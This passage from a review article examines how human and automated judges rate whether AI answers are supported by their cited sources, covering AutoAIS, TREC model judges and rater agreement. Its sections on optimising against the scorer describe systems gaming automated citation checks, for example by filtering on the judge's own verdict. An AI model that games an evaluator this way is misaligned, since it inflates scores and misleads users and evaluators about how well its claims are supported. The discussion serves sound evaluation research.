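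The language of the rating also changed some verdicts. The two groups' majority verdicts differed on 4.1% to 10.5% of the examples, depending on the user's language. Bad translation doesn't seem to be the main reason. In four of the five languages, disagreement was no higher for translated passages, and a manual check found no disagreements caused by translation errors. Some disagreements may come from the raters' cultural background, as with the answer "50" to the question about the United States.

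They chose the ratings in the users' languages as their standard because these come closest to what a user would experience. They also write that agreement for Telugu was eight points higher in Telugu than in English, but their table shows the reverse: 90.3% in Telugu and 98.4% in English. The choice still makes sense for their purpose, but higher agreement isn't a reason for it.

On a small sample, the raters' majority verdicts in the users' languages matched those of experts 91% to 97% of the time. The figure was 54% for untrained raters of news summaries, but short answers are easier to judge. The experts also worked from translated questions and answers, so their verdicts don't fully test how well the raters understood the original languages.

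The panels in the other studies were much smaller. Yan and colleagues had three annotators judge 50 samples from each of three datasets, and used the results only to check their automatic scores. Hirsch and colleagues rated 160 examples themselves, 20 for each combination of task and method. Some of the resulting scores have standard errors of about nine points, so a difference of a few points between methods means little. The researchers were also rating their own methods, although the results did not favour them.

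#### The size of the source

Even with the same raters and unit, a score depends on how much text counts as the source. CORA gives its language model between 5 and 10 passages on average. When Muller and colleagues counted only the top-ranked passage as the source, 11.8% of the Japanese answers were attributable. When they accepted support from any of the passages, the same answers and ratings gave a score of 37.3%. For Finnish, the score rose from 38.7% to 50.9%.

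The AIS definition allows either choice, because it sets no limit on the size of the source. Gao and colleagues limit the source to five short pieces of evidence, so that annotators and users don't have too much to read. They chose this number after finding in 30 examples that five pieces were enough for full support.

*LAQuer* shows how much a shorter source can lower the score. For summaries of several news articles, Hirsch and colleagues found that the full set of articles, averaging about 1,700 words excluding common ones such as "the", supported 91.5% of the facts. When a language model selected only the passages relevant to each fact, the source shrank to about 32 words, counted the same way, and the score fell to 39.0%. The model often left out the broader subject of an article. In one case, it selected passages about several "issues" but none that mentioned the Supreme Court, which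 was also part of the fact.

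## Human AIS ratings as the reference for automated scorers

A panel of people needs many hours to produce AIS ratings for each system. A developer who tests a new version every day can't wait that long, so researchers built software to predict the raters' verdicts. They then needed human ratings to check how accurate the predictions were.

### From entailment classifiers to AutoAIS

The software came from research on natural language inference. In *TRUE*, Honovich and colleagues (2022) compared automatic measures using a collection of existing datasets in which people had marked whether a text was consistent with its source. Gao and colleagues used an entailment classifier from that work to develop RARR, a system that edits machine-written text to fit evidence. They called the classifier-based score auto-AIS, a name that later became AutoAIS.

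Their version works on one sentence at a time. Software first rewrites the sentence so that it makes sense on its own, which does part of the job of finding its explicature. The classifier then estimates the probability that each piece of evidence e entails the sentence s. Gao and colleagues keep the highest probability for each sentence and average these over the n sentences of the text y:

auto-AIS(y, A) = (1 ÷ n) × Σ max NLI(e, s), where the maximum is over all the evidence e in A

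Taking the maximum penalises sentences whose facts come from different passages. The sentence about Mount Rainier would get a low score, because neither of its two passages entails all of it.

Gao and colleagues also had people rate the edited texts, and the human scores often differed from the auto-AIS scores. Answers to factual questions that the dialogue system LaMDA had revised scored 49.9% on auto-AIS and 30.4% with human raters. Across three editing systems and three kinds of text, the automatic score ranged from 1 point below the human score to 20 points above it. The editing systems ranked in the same order on both scores for two of the three kinds of text.

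### The recipe in Attributed QA

Bohnet and colleagues applied the classifier to short answers, each with one Wikipedia paragraph as its source. In one example, the question is "what is the order of the netflix marvel shows?" The answer lists six series from *Daredevil* to *The Punisher*, and the paragraph gives the years in which each one ran. AutoAIS handles such an item as follows:

1. The paragraph is the premise, and the question and answer together are the hypothesis.
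2. A version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, trained on several datasets about entailment and related tasks, gives the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis.
3. If the probability is at least 0.5, the answer counts as attributable.
4. The system's score is the share of its answers that count as attributable.

Scoring with the classifier leaves out much of the human procedure. It has no separate step for checking interpretability, so a reply like "ginger" gets a support score even if nobody could say what it claims. Human raters first read the reply alone, but the classifier receives it together with the source. The classifier also can't flag an item whose source is missing or garbled.

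The classifier also replaces the panel of raters. A probability of 0.6 is the classifier's own estimate, and doesn't mean that three raters in five would say yes. The cut-off of 0.5 replaces the "chosen level of confidence" in the AIS definition. The classifier isn't given the long instructions on surnames, opinions and background knowledge, so it can follow those conventions only as far as its training data happen to reflect them.

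### What a correlation of 0.96 can hide

Bohnet and colleagues used human AIS ratings as the reference for testing AutoAIS. Five trained raters judged each system's answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and the majority decided each rating. The researchers then compared the systems' human and automatic scores using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points plotted from each system's two scores lie exactly on a rising straight line.

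AutoAIS had a correlation of 0.96 with human AIS ratings. Exact match, which checks whether an answer has the same wording as a stored reference answer, had a correlation of 0.45. One system got 65.5% on human AIS and 41.1% on exact match, while another got 46.0% on human AIS and 50.1% on exact match. Exact match doesn't take the source into account, and it fails when a correct answer has different wording, when the reference answer is out of date or when a question has several good answers.

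On single answers, the correlation between AutoAIS and the raters was much lower and varied between systems. Errors on individual answers can cancel out in a system's total. Suppose raters accept 500 of 1,000 answers, and AutoAIS misjudges 15% of the accepted answers and 15% of the rejected ones. It would reject 75 answers that raters accepted and accept 75 that they rejected, so the system would still score 50% despite 150 wrong verdicts. Bohnet and colleagues therefore recommend AutoAIS for comparing systems during development and warn against reading much into individual scores.

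AutoAIS scores can mislead even in comparisons between systems. In both Post-4 and Post-5, PaLM, a large Google language model, answered the question first, and the system then searched for a paragraph to support the answer. Post-5 led by 6.6 points on AutoAIS (48.5% against 41.9%) but by only 0.8 points in human ratings (49.4% against 48.6%). Each human score has a standard error of 1.6 points, so raters found no clear difference between the two.

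The two systems differ in how they search. Post-4 uses BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query, while Post-5 uses GTR, a neural network trained to find relevant passages. They also differ in the example questions in PaLM's prompt and in how many passages they consider. The published results include four pairs of systems that differ only in the search method:

| Examples in the prompt | Passages considered | AutoAIS, BM25 → GTR | Human AIS, BM25 → GTR |
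|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the question | 1 | 42.8% → 48.5% | 47.8% → 49.4% |
| Similar to the question | 50 | 45.3% → 53.9% | 49.1% → 55.6% |
| Random | 1 | 39.9% → 44.2% | 46.9% → 47.4% |
| Random | 50 | 41.9% → 50.1% | 48.6% → 51.9% |

On average, switching to GTR raised AutoAIS by 6.7 points and human AIS by 3.0. Both measures favour GTR in every pair, but a developer who relied on AutoAIS would think the improvement was more than twice as large as human raters found. The correlation between the two measures is still high because the systems' human scores ranged widely, from 26% to over 65%. An error of a few points barely affects the correlation over that range, but it can change which of two similar systems scores higher.

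### Optimising against the scorer

Bohnet and colleagues also tested using AutoAIS within a system to choose citations. They retrieved 50 passages for each question and cited the one with the highest AutoAIS score. This raised the human score of their best system from 65.5% to 71.4%, and that of the best system that searched after answering from 55.6% to 59.0%. However, people rated these passages lower than expected from the trend across the other systems.

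The likely reason is that choosing the highest-scoring passage favors passages the classifier has mistakenly scored too high. Suppose none of the 50 passages supports the answer, and the classifier has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each one, independently of the others. A system that cites one passage at random would get undeserved credit 2% of the time. If it always cites the highest-scoring passage, this rises to 64%, the chance that the classifier wrongly accepts at least one of the 50. Real errors aren't independent, but the top score still becomes less reliable as the number of candidates grows.

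Bohnet and colleagues suggest AutoAIS as a possible, "albeit noisy", training signal. Training would repeatedly select for both wording and passages that score well, so it would tend to teach the system to produce answers that the classifier wrongly accepts. A reward also depends on the score of a single answer, so the correlation on single answers is the relevant one for training, and it is lower than the system-level correlation of 0.96.

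Even a scorer that matched human raters perfectly would reward copying, because AIS itself does. Gao and colleagues point out that an editor could reach 100% attribution by replacing a text with any retrieved document. EFEC, an earlier editing system in their study, showed a milder form of this problem, often cutting a whole passage down to one sentence. It raised the human AIS score of PaLM's answers from 35.4% to 48.3%, while RARR raised it to 43.4%. But EFEC kept the original intent of only 16% of the texts, compared with 90% for RARR. Gao and colleagues therefore combine attribution with a measure of how much of the original text survives.

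In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system to exploit an automatic scorer. The scorer uses the language model Llama 3.3 to check whether a cited document supports a sentence. Before writing its report, the system ran the same check on each candidate sentence and threw out those that failed. In one evaluation, this raised the share of citations the scorer marked as supported from 83% to 99%. In a different evaluation with human judges, versions of the system got between 59% and 80%. The documents and grading differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much of the 99% was undeserved, but the 99% isn't evidence that nearly all the citations were supported.

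Filtering may still have made the reports better. One member of the team found the filtered report's citations more faithful, and Dietz and colleagues recommend the filter for real systems. They object to using the same scorer both to build a system and to evaluate it. They also cite an earlier experiment that measured relevance rather than support. The correlation between a model judge's ranking of systems and people's ranking was 0.89 at first, but it fell to 0.63 once the systems used the judge's own scores, and to 0.38 among the ten best.

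### Citation recall and precision

Researchers soon extended AutoAIS from short answers to long ones with several citations. ALCE, a benchmark that Tianyu Gao and three colleagues published in 2023, uses an entailment classifier to compute two scores, citation recall and citation precision. For recall, it joins all the passages a sentence cites and tests whether together they entail the sentence, so the Mount Rainier sentence could pass if it cited both passages. Precision tests whether each citation is relevant, which AIS does not measure.

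*MAVIS* extends recall and precision to answers that cite images and replaces the classifier with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If each of the two Mount Rainier passages supports half the sentence, recall is 1 because GPT-4.1 scores them together, but precision is 0.5 because it scores each alone. Both citations are needed, so a low precision score doesn't always mean that a citation should be removed.

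ALCE also differs from AIS in judging each sentence separately, without working out what its pronouns refer to, as Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) note in *CiteEval*. In their example, an answer about Newton's first law contains the sentence "It establishes the concept of inertia". An AIS rater would know what "it" means from the rest of the answer, but the classifier is given only this sentence and the cited passages.

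### Why AutoAIS did badly in CiteEval

Xu and colleagues tested AutoAIS on 1,000 answers from four language models and found a much weaker correlation with human ratings than Bohnet and colleagues did. The Pearson correlation between AutoAIS recall and human ratings was 0.41 for single sentences and 0.22 for whole answers. Xu and colleagues' own scorer, which uses GPT-4o, reached 0.73 and 0.67.

However, the human ratings in this study measure overall citation quality, not AIS. Three annotators scored each sentence's citations from 1 to 5. They could see all ten retrieved passages, including those the answer didn't cite, and lowered the score if a citation was redundant or a better source was available. In one example, an answer cites the script of a science-fiction film for the concept of inertia. The script may support the sentence, which is all that AIS requires, but a physics book would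 be a better source.

Before scoring, annotators marked how they would improve the citations. They left 67.8% of the citations unchanged. Only about a third of their edits added missing evidence. The rest removed irrelevant or redundant citations, replaced a weak source with a better one, or added a source for extra credibility. AIS raters would have ignored many of the problems these edits fixed.

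This difference doesn't explain all of the weak result. Another scorer in the comparison, LQAC, also checks whether the citations support a sentence, but uses GPT-4o instead of the T5 classifier. Its recall score correlated with the same human ratings at 0.61 and 0.53. So a stronger model that checked only for support came much closer to the annotators' overall view of quality. *CiteEval* gives good reason not to use AutoAIS to measure citation quality in general, but it doesn't test how well AutoAIS predicts AIS ratings.

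### Human and model judges at TREC

The largest direct comparisons of human and model judges come from TREC, a yearly series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). TREC's track on retrieval-augmented generation tests systems that search for documents and write answers from them. In 2024, Thakur and colleagues had NIST's assessors and GPT-4o grade whether the first passage cited by each sentence gave full, partial or no support. Part of GPT-4o's prompt is based on the central test of AIS. It suggests considering whether it is accurate to say "according to the citation ..." before the statement.

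For 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages, the assessors worked without seeing the model's grade:

| Grade | Human assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 40.8% | 46.1% |
| Partial support | 24.5% | 35.9% |
| No support | 34.7% | 18.0% |

With these shares, chance alone would produce 34% agreement, so the observed 56% gives a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.33. But much of the disagreement was about partial support, a grade that AIS doesn't have. If partial and no support both count as a "no", as they would under AIS, agreement rises to about 74% and kappa to about 0.47. The trained raters in *SEAHORSE* agreed with each other at almost exactly this level, although they judged whole summaries rather than single sentences.

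Human raters and automated scorers ranked the systems similarly, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.79 means that the two rankings put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order.

In 2025, the track used a newer open model, GPT-OSS 120B. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) call it a reliable surrogate for the human assessors when comparing whole systems. But their tables show that the model gave higher scores than the assessors did, by amounts that varied between systems. For the 20 systems that the assessors scored highest for support, the difference ranged from 4 to 31 points.

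A model that overrates some systems more than others can reverse their ranking. The assessors gave one system from the University of Tokyo 54% and another team's system 48%, but the model gave them 60% and 79%. As with Post-4 and Post-5, a strong correlation across all systems didn't guarantee that these two would be ranked correctly.

#### When the human assessor is wrong

The judge who rechecked disputed pairs sided with GPT-4o more often than with the assessors (51% against 31% where assessors hadn't seen its grade), so the assessors may not always have been right when they disagreed with the model. If the judge would also have accepted every grade that GPT-4o and the assessors shared, the judge would match GPT-4o on about 78% of all pairs and the assessors on about 70%. That assumption is generous to both, since the judge didn't recheck any pairs on which they had agreed.

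GPT-4o sometimes missed information at the end of a sentence, confused similar terms such as police and security specialists, or rated a passage as partial support when it only had the same theme. A human assessor might make any of these mistakes too, but a panel is less likely to make them all on the same item.

Whether a scorer has made a mistake sometimes depends on how strict it should be. One answer describes Taylor Swift's relationship with Taylor Lautner as controversial because of their ages. The passage gives their ages and says the relationship was possibly illegal in many states. Thakur and colleagues treat "full support" as the correct label and GPT-4o's "partial support" as an error, but a strict AIS rater could object that the passage never calls the relationship controversial.

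### Newer model judges

Models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, and several studies from 2026 compare newer models with people. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* checks claims in AI-written search answers. *LegalCiteTrust* covers citations in Chinese legal research reports, *Verifiable by Construction* covers clinical claims with supporting quotes, and *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* covers reports on humanitarian emergencies.

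| Study | Judge | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Several, including GPT-5.2 | 80% to 90% with one of two annotators | 88% on 49 claims |
| *LegalCiteTrust* | A language model | Kappa 0.82 with one expert | Not given |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kappa 0.86 and 0.81 with two annotators | Kappa 0.85 |
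| *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* | Gemini | Kappa 0.86 on professional reports, 0.73 on machine-written ones | Not given |
| *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* | Luna | Kappa 0.76 on professional reports, 0.47 on machine-written ones | Not given |

The clinical study gives the clearest evidence that a model judge can match ordinary annotators, because its judge agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But it covers only 70 pairs, and the evidence in each was a short quote, which made the task easier than searching a news article. The legal study's 0.82 also reflects whether a citation exists and whether it applies to the case, so it doesn't measure support alone.

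The judges also differed in strictness. In the clinical study, the model disagreed with one annotator six times and with the other eight times, and gave the lower grade every time. In the search study, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it was quicker to treat a claim as overstated. GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B had been too lenient at TREC. Replacing one judge with another can therefore change a system's score even if its answers stay the same.

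Luna's results matter most to anyone who wants to rely on an earlier validation. Its kappa was 0.76 on professional reports, which would have looked acceptable if researchers had tested nothing else, but only 0.47 on machine-written reports, which are the main use for such judges. With only 50 items of each kind, the size of the drop is uncertain, but Gemini's agreement also fell.

Validating an automated judge also requires people to rate the same quality that the judge scores. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which a Gemini model grades AI-written answers to computer science questions, partly on whether citations support their claims. When experts ranked whole answers by preference, they agreed with each other 55% of the time and with the benchmark 52%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that such rankings work best for comparing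 systems, and that to check a single measure, such as citation support, experts need to judge it directly.

### Whether people must remain the reference

The case for model judges is strongest for routine checking. They can read every cited passage without getting tired, and the best of them agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. A validation study can hardly show more than that, because disagreement between raters limits how well any scorer can match them. When a model judge and a person disagree, as at TREC, the person may have read carelessly. A current model judge is probably at least as good as one hurried rater at telling a good system from a poor one.

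But AIS defines attribution by what a generic hearer would affirm, not by what a model judge decides. Some judges in the studies above are stricter than people and others are more lenient, and without human ratings we couldn't tell which come closer to that definition. Those ratings might be a better reference if they came from an expert panel rather than a crowd of ordinary raters.

Agreement between several models is a poor substitute for human ratings. Thakur and colleagues also gave the disputed pairs to Llama 3.1, which agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the assessors. When the assessors had worked without seeing GPT-4o's grades, Llama's kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. Both models rated about half of these pairs as partial support, while the independent human judge rated half of them as full support. The models may both have been right, but models that learn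 from similar text can easily share a tendency like this, and a vote among them would then reinforce it.

Human ratings are also a weaker check if the raters see the model's verdict first. With this in mind, the organisers of another TREC track collected human judgements of short reports with no language model involved, then used material from that work to guide the automatic scoring of longer reports (*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, 2026).

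A fairly small sample of human ratings can correct a model judge's score. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a system's 10,000 answers. People then rate 200 accepted answers and 200 rejected ones, and find that the sources support 90% of the accepted answers and 20% of the rejected ones. The corrected score is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. If the developer then trains the system against the same judge, people might confirm only 70% of the answers it accepts. With the other figures unchanged, the corrected score would be 60%, although the judge would still accept 80% of the answers. Each new version of the system therefore needs its own sample of human ratings.
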